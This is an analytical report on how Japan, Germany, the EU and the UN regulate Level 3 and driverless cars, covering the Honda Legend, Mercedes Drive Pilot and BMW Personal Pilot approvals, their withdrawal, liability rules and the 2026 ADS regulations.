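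The same notice contains exceptions to the old standard. A system may start its minimum risk manoeuvre before ten seconds have passed if this does not endanger other traffic. It no longer needs two separate signs that the driver is available, and it may take an "appropriate" time to check instead of 30 seconds. It may also change lanes to reach the hard shoulder, whereas the standard required the car to slow down in its lane.

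This is the 2023 version of the notice, and the wording in force on 11 November 2020 may have been different. However, MLIT's March 2020 summary already announced exemptions for makers that took alternative measures. The Legend is also evidence that such exceptions existed by then, because it can change lanes to the shoulder if the driver fails to respond, which the original R157 did not allow. Unless the ministry treated that as a separate function, the car needed an exception. If several of the exceptions applied, the Legend's approval differed from R157 more than the matching figures suggest, though the difference over the shoulder manoeuvre was arguably to the car's advantage.

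### Traffic Jam Pilot

The system's name describes its limits fairly. It starts below about 30 km/h and works up to about 50 km/h. Honda's slides give the other main conditions:

- The car is on an expressway, or a connected road for motor vehicles only, with a barrier between the two directions.
- It is not in a sharp bend, a service area or a toll plaza.
- Its lane is congested or nearly so, and the vehicles ahead and behind are driving near the middle of the lane.
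- Heavy rain, snow, dense fog or low sun does not prevent the sensors from recognising other vehicles and the road.
- The car is receiving correct map and satellite positioning data.
- The driver is sitting properly, wears the seat belt and is not operating the pedals or the wheel.

The two speed limits presumably keep the system from switching on and off whenever a queue speeds up a little. Staying below 50 km/h also gives the car more time before it must brake for an obstacle. At 50 km/h it needs 19.3 metres to stop at 5 m/s², so with the minimum sensor range of 46 metres it could wait 1.9 seconds before braking, compared with 1.1 seconds at 60 km/h. Requiring a vehicle behind helps if the car has to stop in its lane, because that vehicle is already moving slowly.

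Honda's 2021 slides show a system that combines five lidars (laser scanners), five radars, and cameras with a high-definition map. One camera watches the driver, and a sensor in the steering wheel detects whether the driver is holding it. The brakes and steering have backups, and a second battery can supply power. The ministry's standards require such redundancy. Without it, a car that lost its power supply could not keep driving while the driver got ready to take over.

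Traffic Jam Pilot takes over from a Level 2 mode in which the driver may already have both hands off the wheel, so the car uses lights to show whether the driver still has to watch the road. A light on the steering wheel shows that hands-off driving is active. Lights by the navigation screen and the glovebox turn blue when Traffic Jam Pilot takes over, and all the lights blink orange when the driver must take back control.

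If the driver does not respond, the alarm gets louder and the seat belt vibrates. The car then slows down with its hazard lights on, sounds its horn and moves towards the shoulder if there is one. Honda says the car may stop without changing lanes, depending on the situation.

### Honda's evidence

Honda says it simulated about 10 million traffic patterns and drove test cars about 1.3 million kilometres on Japanese expressways. Honda's *Initiatives in the area of Automated Driving Technology* explains that the company had to establish its own verification process because no worldwide standards or assessment procedures existed yet. This fits the Japanese standard, which required the maker to prove its case by simulation but gave little detail on how.

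Some of the simulations included actual equipment from the car. Honda also used the road tests to make the simulations more realistic, which partly answers the common objection that a simulator tests only what its designers put into it. But 10 million simulations is fewer than it sounds. If a scenario depends on seven quantities, such as the speeds of two cars, the gap between them and the curve of the road, testing ten values of each takes 10 million combinations. How well Honda covered the dangerous scenarios depends on how it chose which ones to simulate, which can't be judged from the total.

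Honda's road tests covered 1.3 million kilometres, 625 times the distance of a 16-hour drive at 130 km/h, the longest drive that R157's road test would normally require. By the rule of three, driving that far without a crash would rule out only crash rates above about one per 433,000 kilometres. Even this would hold only if the finished software drove the whole distance in the traffic jams for which Honda designed it. Test cars normally run many versions of the software, and Honda does not say how many of the kilometres were in congestion.

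Honda concluded that the system would not cause collisions and could be expected to halve the number of crashes with injuries or deaths in congested expressway traffic. No finite amount of testing could prove the first claim. The second is plausible, because a system that monitors the road continuously should prevent many low-speed rear-end collisions. However, it must depend largely on the simulations, since crashes with injuries in slow traffic are too rare for the road tests alone to show a halving.

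### After the first car

Honda began leasing the Legend on 5 March 2021, six weeks after R157 entered into force. It planned to build 100 and offered them only on lease, with a reference price of 11 million yen.

A fleet of that size can add little to the evidence. If each of the 100 cars covered 1,000 kilometres a year under Traffic Jam Pilot, which is 40 hours at an average of 25 km/h, the fleet would need 13 years to match the distance of Honda's road tests. Even several years without a failure would provide almost no evidence about rare failures. The cars did show that a manufacturer could get a Level 3 system approved and into customers' hands.

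On the day the leases began, MLIT also approved small Level 3 passenger carts in the town of Eiheiji (MLIT, *国内初！ 遠隔型自動運転システムによる自動運転車（レベル３）の認可について*, 2021). They entered regular service on 25 March. Tada, in *Efforts of Road Transport Bureau, MLIT For the Realization of Automated Driving*, says the carts follow a wire in the ground along two kilometres of a former railway line, at no more than 12 km/h. One remote operator oversees three carts. R157 could not have covered them because it requires a driver in the seat.

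The government also planned for private cars to drive themselves outside traffic jams. MLIT's *自動運転を巡る最近の動向* (2020) sets a target of Level 4 on motorways by around 2025, and names the lack of international standards for more advanced functions as the main difficulty. WP.29 did not adopt the ADS regulation, which covers Levels 3 and 4, until June 2026.

Japan has also been reviewing its national rules. A 2025 draft report by an MLIT panel, *自動運転車の安全性能確保策に関する検討会報告書（案）*, considers more specific standards, changes for driverless vehicles, and ways to make existing vehicles comply with updated standards. The Legend illustrates this last problem because its type could stay under rules that the ministry had deleted before any customer drove the car.

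## How Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's and BMW's systems

Germany began allowing drivers of automated cars to look away from the road in June 2017, almost three years before Japan did, but the KBA approved its first Level 3 system a year after Japan had approved Honda's. This was partly because EU law regulates the technical side of cars so completely that member states cannot write their own standards, as the *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021), the federal government's review of the 2017 law, explains. Japan's ministry could publish a national standard and approve the Legend under it, while Germany could only change its traffic law and then wait for a UN or EU rule, or seek an EU exemption.

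### What the 2017 law lets the driver do

An amendment to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty that requires a person to control the car, took effect for Germany in March 2016. The Bundestag passed the national law on 30 March 2017 and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, agreed to it on 12 May, according to the reinsurer Gen Re.

The new rules are in sections 1a and 1b of the Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 2003). While the system drives, the driver may turn their attention away from the traffic and the controls, but must stay alert enough to take over at any time. Whoever switches the system on is still legally the driver, even while not steering.

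The driver must take over without delay if the system requests it. They must also do so if they notice, or should notice because of obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. A driver watching a film might therefore still have to notice that heavy snow has begun to fall, even if the car has not reacted to it.

The government's review interprets "without delay" as "without culpable hesitation", which courts must judge case by case, rather than as a fixed ten seconds. In normal circumstances, R157 forbids the car to start its minimum risk manoeuvre until ten seconds after the takeover request, but a driver who finishes reading a paragraph and takes the wheel after nine seconds may still have broken the law.

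Before the law passed, the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) objected in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that the bill defined neither a timely request nor the intended use of a system. It also wanted the law to prescribe technical measures against improper use. In a paper published by the Bundestag, the Bundesrat complained that the bill shifted the remaining risks largely onto the driver.

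R157 later settled much of this through requirements on the car's design. It sets a minimum warning time and prohibits the system from switching on outside its operating conditions, whereas the act requires only that the car alert the driver to improper use. But R157 binds the manufacturer and doesn't give courts a standard for how quickly a driver should have reacted.

The act also used the awkward term "highly or fully automated" functions, and lawyers disagreed over whether this covered Level 4 as well as Level 3. In March 2026 the Bundestag passed a bill to change the term to "automated driving", and the states agreed in May (Bundesrat, *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026).

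### Who pays after a crash

*Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, sets out who would be liable if a car under automated control ran into a stationary lorry.

The car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable even if nobody made a mistake. A software fault does not remove this liability, because the law treats it as part of the ordinary danger of running a car. The injured person can claim directly from the keeper's insurer without having to prove what went wrong inside the car. For automated driving, parliament doubled the limit on this liability for injuries and deaths to €10 million.

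The law also presumes that the driver was at fault, but the driver can rebut this by showing that they took proper care. The car's records are relevant evidence. R157's recorder logs the date and time when control passes between the driver and the system or the system asks the driver to take over, and German law requires the car to store its position as well.

The insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker. This is difficult in practice because the insurer has to prove a specific defect in complex software and has limited access to the data. A new EU directive expressly treats software as a product and eases the burden of proof in technically complex cases. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

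This arrangement protects victims well. It is less certain that the company that wrote the software will bear the cost, because that depends on a second dispute between the insurer and the manufacturer.

### Audi and the missing approval rule

The 2017 law applied only to cars whose automated functions met an international technical rule in force in Germany or had an EU exemption for new technology, and no such rule existed at the time.

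Drivers had the right to read in a car that was driving itself, but existing rules prevented authorities from approving such a car by the normal route. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Autonomes und automatisiertes Fahren auf der Straße* (2018) identifies R79, the UN steering regulation, as the obstacle. The version then in force expressly excluded autonomous steering, and above 12 km/h it also prohibited automated steering that the driver could override.

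Audi faced this problem with a traffic-jam system, similar to Drive Pilot, that it had developed for its A8 saloon. It later gave up seeking approval in Europe and the United States, according to the news item *Mercedes Drive Pilot Level 3 Autonomous System to Launch in Germany* (2021).

Even without the rule, a maker could apply for the exemption if a member state supported it. That state had to defend the application before a committee in Brussels, preferably with reports from a technical service, and the approval could be limited in time or in the number of cars. The German government says that this made approval possible at any time. However, no maker had used the exemption by April 2021.

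The government suggests two reasons, the late arrival of R157 and the effort needed to fully develop the technology while the requirements were still under discussion. Audi's retreat fits both, but the missing UN rule cannot explain why Audi also gave up in the United States, where no federal authority approves cars before sale. Audi's case shows that a traffic law alone did not bring a Level 3 car to market, but it does not show that an approval rule would have been enough.

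### The approval of 2 December 2021

R157 entered into force in January 2021, and the KBA first approved a system under it just over ten months later. The government knew of no application as of mid-April, so the formal procedure probably took less than eight months. Mercedes-Benz must have done most of the development while the regulation was still in draft.

The approval covered the Drive Pilot system rather than a new car. Mercedes-Benz planned to offer the system first in the S-Class and then in the electric EQS, according to Autovista24's *Mercedes-Benz gains type approval for L3 autonomous system* (2021). In its announcement, reproduced in EV Trader's *First internationally valid system approval for conditionally automated driving* (2021), the company promised the first sales in the first half of 2022 and gave the maximum speed as 60 km/h.

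KBA president Richard Damm called the approval "an important first step on the road to automation", Hübner reported. TÜV Rheinland ran the tests for the later increase to 95 km/h, but the KBA has refused to release the file containing the 2021 test reports. Outsiders therefore cannot check which cut-ins the testers staged or how long the car drove in traffic.

The UN text has a much clearer legal role in Germany than in Japan. Germany's Road Traffic Act normally required Level 3 driving to be covered by an international rule, and R157 was the first rule that qualified. Without R157, Mercedes-Benz would have needed the exemption, which nobody had tried.

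### How Drive Pilot met the requirements

Mercedes-Benz started from the cameras, radars and ultrasonic sensors of its ordinary assistance package. It added a lidar, a camera in the rear window, microphones and a sensor in the wheel arch that detects water on the road.

Each addition helps the car do something that assistance systems leave to the driver. The lidar gives the car a second way to measure the distance to an obstacle, using a laser instead of radio waves. The microphones and rear camera help it notice an approaching ambulance.

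The wetness sensor helps the car keep its stopping distance within the range of its other sensors. If the tyres allow only 3 m/s² of braking, a car needs 46.3 metres to stop from 60 km/h, and the minimum sensor range at that speed is 46 metres. A car with only the minimum range would therefore have to detect that the road is slippery in time to slow down or hand control back to the driver.

Like Honda's Legend, Drive Pilot has backup systems for braking, steering and electrical power. At 95 km/h, the car travels 264 metres in the ten seconds after a transition demand. If nobody takes over, it travels another 87 metres while braking at 4 m/s², so it needs working brakes and steering for 351 metres in total.

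Mercedes-Benz located the car using a high-definition map and a satellite system accurate to within centimetres. Ordinary satellite navigation could confuse a motorway with a service road only a few metres away.

At launch, Drive Pilot worked on 13,190 kilometres of autobahn, according to *Mercedes-Benz gets green light for Level 3 autonomous tech* (Mahoney, 2021). That is roughly the length of the whole German motorway network, so the map excluded very little. The main restriction was the system's 60 km/h speed limit, because motorway traffic rarely moves slower than that unless it is congested.

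### Later limits: 95 km/h and BMW

In December 2024, the KBA approved Drive Pilot for speeds up to 95 km/h, an approval that had to be based on the 01 series of R157. According to the 2026 paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the faster version works only in the right-hand lane and behind another vehicle.

Neither condition is in R157. The right-hand lane probably made the approval easier, because the car can reach the hard shoulder from there in a single lane change. A vehicle ahead gives some evidence that the lane is clear, although that vehicle can hide an obstacle until it swerves.

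Under these two conditions, the driver usually has to follow a lorry. Heavy lorries may drive at 80 km/h on German motorways. At that speed 100 kilometres take 75 minutes, compared with 46 minutes at 130 km/h, so an S-Class owner who wants to read on the way has to accept a journey about half an hour longer.

BMW received the KBA's second approval under R157 for its Personal Pilot L3. BMW Group's November 2023 announcement, *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*, stresses that the system works in the dark. It also ties the function to BMW's online services, which are valid for two years. Sales in Germany began in March 2024.

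According to BMW Blog, BMW's system works only up to 60 km/h and not in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain, or in wintry conditions below 3°C. The 01 series of amendments to UN Regulation No. 157 had been in force for more than a year when the system was approved, so UN rules no longer capped its speed at 60 km/h. BMW could have applied for approval at a higher speed, but the system would have needed longer-range sensing and automatic lane changes to the shoulder.

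| System | Limit | Where the limit came from |
|---|---|---|
| Drive Pilot, 2022 | 60 km/h | R157, original text |
| Drive Pilot, 2022 | Motorways with a central barrier, closed to pedestrians and cyclists | R157 |
| Drive Pilot, 2022 | 13,190 km of mapped autobahn | Mercedes-Benz |
| Drive Pilot, 2025 | 95 km/h, right-hand lane, behind another vehicle | Mercedes-Benz; R157 allows up to 130 km/h |
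| Personal Pilot L3, 2024 | 60 km/h | BMW; R157 allowed up to 130 km/h |
| Personal Pilot L3, 2024 | No rain, roadworks or wintry conditions below 3°C | BMW, which must declare its operating conditions under R157 |

The KBA may have pressed for some of the limits that the table attributes to the makers. R157 lets a maker declare narrow conditions and prove compliance only for those, so the same restrictions could come from a cautious maker or a cautious authority.

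### Drive Pilot in the United States

Mercedes-Benz wanted to offer Drive Pilot in the United States and China as soon as their laws allowed it, according to DW's *Germany green lights Mercedes-Benz's hands-free design*. Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* reports that the system launched in the United States in late 2023 on the S-Class and EQS. The KBA's approval had no legal force there. Mercedes-Benz certified its cars under the federal standards, none of which covers Level 3 driving, and dealt with individual states over their traffic and vehicle laws. California and Nevada allowed the system.

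The UN rules may still have indirectly affected the American version of Mercedes-Benz's system. Carscoops reported that this version remained limited to 60 km/h (37 mph), "pending further regulatory approval", after the German one had reached 95 km/h. The original R157 limit was also 60 km/h, so Mercedes-Benz apparently exported a system it had designed for the UN rules.

The rules for software updates differ between the United States and Germany. In June 2025 MBUSA, Mercedes-Benz's American arm, told dealers to install new Drive Pilot software that made the system available in more situations, including certain construction zones. The service campaign notified owners by letter and by a message on the car's screen. Under type approval, Mercedes-Benz would have had to report such a change to the authority first.

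### Sales and withdrawal

Nobody outside the companies knows how many German cars have a Level 3 system. Both makers sold it as an optional extra for about €6,000. The KBA counts new S-Class and 7 Series cars without recording which options they have, and the Federal Statistical Office has no figures either, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

Car sales limited how much Mercedes-Benz could earn from Drive Pilot. Consumer Reports put annual S-Class sales at about 6,500, apparently for the United States. If every one of those buyers had paid the German price for Drive Pilot, the income would have been €39 million a year. That is little for a function that needs its own sensors, backup systems, maps, approval and long-term monitoring, and certainly far fewer buyers chose it.

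The missing numbers also make it impossible to judge safety from experience. R157 requires the makers to report critical incidents to the KBA but not to the public, so an absence of news about crashes is weak evidence of safety. Suppose that 1,000 cars each used the system for 20 hours a year at an average of 40 km/h, for a total of 800,000 kilometres a year. By the rule of three, a crash-free year would rule out only rates above about one per 267,000 kilometres. Two or three years of such driving would provide some evidence about common faults but no useful evidence about fatal ones.

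Mercedes-Benz announced in January 2026 that the revised S-Class would not have a Level 3 system for the time being. BMW followed within weeks. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that the facelifted 7 Series, due in late April, would go without Personal Pilot L3. According to BMW Blog, BMW confirmed this after its annual conference. Mercedes-Benz also ended the American version of Drive Pilot.

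Neither maker's flagship saloon now offers Level 3 driving. In May 2026 the parliamentary paper still listed the EQS among the models with an approved system, alongside the two saloons that were losing their systems. The KBA's approvals did not end when the option was withdrawn, and the makers must still monitor the cars already on the road. Those cars could become an early test case for Germany's question of who looks after an automated system once production has ended.

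### Cost, speed or a cheaper rival

BMW blamed a mismatch between cost and customer demand. The sensors and computers were expensive, and drivers could use the system only in limited situations. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* lists similar reasons for Mercedes-Benz, along with changes among its suppliers.

The strongest competitors to the Level 3 systems were the makers' own Level 2 systems. BMW Blog compared the €6,000 price of Personal Pilot L3 with €1,450 for the hands-off Level 2 system in the new iX3, which the 7 Series was also due to get. Particle.news' *BMW Drops Level 3 on 7 Series Facelift*, an automated digest of press reports, adds that the Level 2 system works at up to 130 km/h and changes lanes when the driver confirms with a glance. It is approved as a driver control assistance system, and BMW can use that approval in 60 countries.

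| | Personal Pilot L3 | BMW's hands-off Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Price in Germany | About €6,000 at launch, later €5,110 | €1,450 |
| Maximum speed | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
| Hands | Off the wheel | Off the wheel |
| Eyes | May leave the road | Must stay on the road |
| UN regulation | R157 | R171 |

R171 requires the system to check that the driver is watching the road and to warn them if not. It does not require the car to drive itself for ten seconds when the driver is unprepared, so the manufacturer can omit much of the equipment that R157 makes necessary. It also does not depend on a change in traffic law that lets drivers look away.

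A hypothetical buyer who keeps the car for four years and spends 50 hours a year in slow motorway traffic would pay €30 for each hour of Level 3 driving. If the same buyer used the Level 2 system for 150 hours a year, at any motorway speed, each hour would cost about €2.40. An hour of Level 3 driving is worth more because the driver can work or watch a film, but it would have to be worth about twelve times as much to be equally good value.

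The 60 km/h speed limit alone does not seem to explain why Mercedes-Benz dropped Drive Pilot from the S-Class. The company did so only 13 months after the system reached 95 km/h in December 2024. That was too short a time for a proper market test, and following a lorry is not what most buyers mean by automated motorway driving. Still, if the lower limit had been the only obstacle, raising it should have given the company a reason to continue.

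According to the same parliamentary paper, German companies and several studies point instead to a lack of harmonised international rules and technical standards, which they say prevents the companies from selling enough Level 3 and Level 4 cars outside Germany. For Level 3 this is only partly convincing, because R157 is a harmonised rule. National traffic laws still differ, and this causes much more trouble for Level 3 systems than for R171 systems.

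*BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026), by the market research company TechInsights, agrees that the narrow operating conditions and the price kept the system a novelty. It also says that the makers managed the handover problem without solving it. The experiments on drivers support that technical judgement, but nothing suggests that fear of bad handovers kept buyers away, and most probably never got as far as worrying about them.

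Liability may also have been a factor, though neither company has cited it. Drivers are allowed to read while a Level 3 system is driving, so if it fails to detect an obstacle, the maker is the obvious party for an insurer to pursue, whereas a Level 2 driver should have seen the obstacle.

Price and limited use together are thus the best-supported explanation, and hands-off Level 2 systems made both weaknesses more obvious. The change has a safety drawback. R157 requires a car to avoid collisions by itself, while R171 relies on a person to keep watching a system that rarely needs help. That task made people sleepy in the simulator studies. A driver with a good hands-off system may be tempted to read anyway, without the backup systems that Drive Pilot had for that purpose.

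Stellantis has made a retreat similar to those of BMW and Mercedes-Benz, according to Carscoops. Mercedes-Benz describes its withdrawal as a pause. According to WardsAuto, it has moved its engineers to a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph. That is 130 km/h, the maximum R157 allows.

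## What the lane-keeping rules leave out for cars without a fallback driver

A robotaxi could not switch on an ALKS, because R157 allows the system to start only with a belted driver in the seat. Driverless fleets have nevertheless grown, while Mercedes-Benz and BMW have withdrawn their Level 3 options. Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Regulators have written several sets of rules for driverless vehicles since R157.

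| Rules | Vehicles | Who decides | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Road Traffic Act, sections 1d to 1l | Driverless vehicles in defined operating areas | The KBA for the vehicle, a state authority for the area | In force since July 2021 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Driverless vehicles in set areas, on fixed routes or in car parks | The approval authority of one member state | In force since 2022, amended in March 2026 |
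| UN Regulation No. 185 (the ADS regulation) | Cars, vans, buses, lorries and light four-wheelers | The authority of one party to the 1958 Agreement | Expected to enter into force in January 2027 |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Passenger and goods vehicles | Each party to the 1998 Agreement, under its own law | Adopted in June 2026 |

Germany acted first, with a 2021 law that allows a vehicle without a driver on public roads if the KBA has granted an operating permit and the competent state authority has approved the area where it will run. A person called the technical supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off remotely and authorise manoeuvres, but doesn't have to watch it continuously.

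The EU followed with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets its own performance requirements and tests. Member states still regulate traffic and local transport services, so EU approval alone does not entitle an operator to start a taxi service in Hamburg.

### The two UN texts of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted two nearly identical sets of rules for automated driving, each under a different treaty. Document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139, which UN News linked to as the new framework, is the global technical regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Document 137 is the UN regulation for type approval.

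Other countries must accept approvals granted under the UN regulation, which falls under the 1958 Agreement, but the global technical regulation creates no such approvals. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 Agreement is expected to start a national process for adopting some or all of the global regulation's text, and must give WP.29 its reasons in writing if it cannot. The United States, Canada and China voted for the global regulation. A robotaxi approved in Germany under the UN regulation would therefore gain no right to operate in California.

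The United Nations notified the parties to the 1958 Agreement of the UN regulation on 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). They have until 30 January 2027 to object. At least 13 of the 62 parties would have to object to block the regulation. That is unlikely, because more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour.

Both texts rely on evidence from the maker more than on prescribed tests. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by a law firm of the draft global text, the central document is a safety case, in which the maker sets out its claims, arguments and evidence that no unreasonable risk remains. The maker also needs:

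- a safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, with periodic internal and external audits
- results from simulation, track tests and real traffic
- a process for monitoring vehicles in service and reporting safety-relevant events to the authorities
- a data storage system that authorities can read.

R157 already has a version of each, alongside fixed distances, formulas and compulsory tests. The ADS regulation instead makes them the main proof of safety.

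### Failures with nobody to take over

A car without a fallback driver has no reason to wait the ten seconds that R157 gives a driver to take over, so it can begin its minimum risk manoeuvre at once. Braking at 4 m/s² from 60 km/h, it stops within 35 metres, compared with about 200 metres if it waits first.

A car without a fallback driver will have to stop much more often than a Level 3 car. Suppose 10,000 Level 3 cars each issue one transition demand a day and drivers answer 99 per cent of them, so that about 100 cars stop in traffic. Without drivers, all 10,000 would stop unless they could deal with the cause themselves. A driverless car therefore needs to handle the roadworks and heavy rain that a Level 3 car may leave to its driver, or detect them in advance and avoid them.

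The European Commission's regulation requires the car to recognise the limits of its operational design domain, anticipate leaving it, and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches the boundary. The car must stop "in the safest possible place", aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s², and may drive on only after its self-checks or an operator has confirmed that the cause has gone. A small fault that leaves the system able to drive safely doesn't require a stop. The approval tests must also confirm that the car does not block the lane through too many such manoeuvres, but the regulation sets no numerical limit.

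EU law also requires a vehicle with both a manual and a driverless mode to be stationary when it switches between them. This avoids the problem studied in the driver experiments, because nobody has to understand moving traffic within a few seconds of putting down a book. The rule is safe, but it excludes the kind of private car that Mercedes-Benz and BMW sold, whose driver hands over control on the motorway and takes it back before the exit. Such cars stay under R157.

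The UN drafters also changed the vocabulary. A late amendment to the global text, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term is more accurate for a car that stops in a live motorway lane, since such a stop reduces one risk and creates another. Another amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs requires the maker to describe how each feature responds to failures, for instance by continuing on a partial system, using a backup or switching functions off. Neither change makes a stop in a live lane safer, because its safety depends on how much driving ability the vehicle keeps after a failure, which the maker must justify in its safety case.

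### Junctions, pedestrians and cyclists

R157 keeps ALKS off any road that pedestrians or cyclists may use, so it has no rules for giving way at a crossroads, turning across oncoming traffic or passing a cyclist, all of which a robotaxi does on almost every trip.

At junctions, the European Commission limits how much the automated car may inconvenience traffic with priority. Ideally, that traffic should not have to slow down. In dense traffic, the car may pull out in front of a crossing vehicle only if the other driver could stop before the point where their paths meet by braking at no more than 3 m/s² after a 1.5-second reaction time.

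At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the other driver covers 20.8 metres while reacting and 32.2 metres while braking, a total of 53 metres, or 3.8 seconds of driving. At 100 km/h, the total is 170 metres. A driverless car crossing a rural main road must therefore detect traffic further to the side than the 150 metres R157 requires an ALKS to detect ahead at 130 km/h.

The rules for pedestrians and cyclists are much stricter than the emergency-braking rules in R152. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h and a cyclist who crosses at up to 15 km/h. Under R152, a car driving at 60 km/h may hit that cyclist at up to 40 km/h.

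The stricter limit mainly requires earlier prediction. The EU assumes braking at 6 m/s² with a delay equivalent to 0.25 seconds, so a car at 60 km/h must begin to respond about 1.6 seconds before it would hit the cyclist. The cyclist is then almost six metres outside the path of a car 1.8 metres wide, twice as far as when the brakes must start under R152. A cyclist at that distance may still stop at the kerb or turn along the road.

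If a parked van hides a pedestrian, the car only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A car travelling at 50 km/h could therefore comply and still hit the pedestrian at 30 km/h. With the same reduction, a car travelling at 30 km/h would hit the pedestrian at 10 km/h. The approach speed matters more than the braking here, but the EU text covers approach speed only through a general requirement for "anticipatory behaviour" around road users who may be hidden. An authority would have to decide for itself whether 50 km/h was too fast for that street.

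The EU also adapted R157's cut-in formula, reducing the time allowed for perception and brake build-up from 0.35 to 0.25 seconds. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, the car must avoid a collision if the gap is more than 7.9 metres, compared with 8.7 under R157.

Hard braking can throw standing bus passengers to the floor, so when another vehicle cuts in, the formula assumes that a bus carrying them brakes at only 2.4 m/s². The bus has to avoid the collision only if the gap is more than 15.8 metres. For pedestrians and cyclists, the assumed braking rate returns to 6 m/s². The difference is defensible because people in the other car have belts and airbags to protect them, while pedestrians don't. It also fits another EU requirement, that the system must not put the lives of people inside the vehicle above those outside. Like the German law, the EU regulation forbids the system to weigh people by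 personal characteristics, such as age, when it cannot avoid endangering someone.

Testing covers T-junctions, crossroads and roundabouts, with and without other traffic, and a right turn across the path of a cyclist. The authority chooses the exact speeds and positions, as it does under R157.

The UN texts of 2026 have no equivalent figures. They require the system to detect and respond to relevant objects and not to cause collisions. The manufacturer must show in its safety case what those requirements mean at a roundabout.

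### Roadworks and police

Roadworks are only a recommended scenario in R157's public-road test, and police directing traffic are among the extra track scenarios that an authority may request. A driver in the seat can take over in both situations. Events in California in November 2026 showed what can happen when there is no driver.

On 5 November, three cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Around the same time, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were carrying out a traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back all the traffic behind them. A driver filmed it, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent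 hazard" warning* (2026).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways on 11 November, saying its cars kept entering work zones "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. Waymo had already paused its freeway service in several cities in May to improve how its cars respond to construction. After the order, it also stopped freeway driving in its other markets but continued its service on ordinary streets.

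Three cars made the same mistake at the same closure, which matters for testing because cars running the same software are likely to fail at the same layouts. Workers behind the cones may then face several cars in a row. Human drivers misread cones for different reasons, so one driver's error doesn't help much in predicting the next driver's.

A few test runs would catch a system's misreading of work zones only if the test layout happened to be confusing. A system that misreads one work zone in a hundred would pass ten different work zones without an error about 90 per cent of the time. If 1,000 such cars each met one work zone a day, about ten cars a day would drive into one.

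A human in the driver's seat would have been a limited safeguard, because an R157 car issues a transition demand for roadworks only once it detects them. A car that mistook the closure for an open lane would not have warned anybody. The driver might still have looked up and seen the cones, and German law obliges drivers to take over when obvious circumstances call for it. A car with an empty driver's seat lacks that backup.

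For approval, the European Commission requires the system to respond to roadworks, road safety officers and police. If the vehicle's operating conditions include these situations, the on-road tests must cover stop instructions from an officer, cones, temporary signs and closed lanes, each with and without a vehicle ahead. These requirements are a clear improvement on R157, but they don't specify how many roadwork layouts to test, and testing the response to an officer's raised hand doesn't test the response to a patrol car weaving slowly across a motorway.

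If the vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law, such as by crossing a solid white line to pass a broken-down van, German law requires it to stop safely and propose a manoeuvre to the technical supervisor. This works only when the software detects a problem, and the Waymo cars on US 101 evidently did not treat the closure as one.

California's order resembles in-service monitoring, the last step in the UN texts. The department acted six days after the incident on Route 101. Before Waymo may return, it must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. In effect, the state is asking for part of a safety case after the cars have been on the road. Under the ADS regulation, an authority would have the safety case beforehand and could check which work zones the maker had considered.

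### Remote operators and passengers

R157 has no rules for people who help a car from a control room, or for passengers who cannot drive it. The European Commission defines a "remote intervention operator", who may do a limited set of things:

- ask the system to start a minimal risk manoeuvre
- confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is standing still
- after such a stop, request a move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h
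- change the route or the stopping points, and help passengers.

The operator is not allowed to drive, and the system remains responsible for every movement. In Germany, the vehicle must also check any manoeuvre the technical supervisor specifies and refuse it if it would endanger people. If the radio link breaks, the vehicle must stop safely by itself, so a slow or lost connection causes a delay instead of a crash.

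Passengers get equipment that a car with a driver doesn't need. They must be able to request a stop and, in an emergency, to get out. If the safety concept includes a remote operator, passengers need an audio and video link to that person. The operator must be able to see the inside and surroundings of the vehicle on camera and open powered doors remotely.

The EU's performance requirements do not limit how long an operator may take to answer or how many vehicles one operator may supervise. Suppose one person supervises 20 vehicles and each problem takes three minutes to resolve. If five vehicles stop at the same unexpected closure, the last blocks the road for 12 minutes before the operator gets to it. The maker has to explain its remote operation in the safety concept, and the authority must test cases such as a missing operator, so a good audit could expose the problem.

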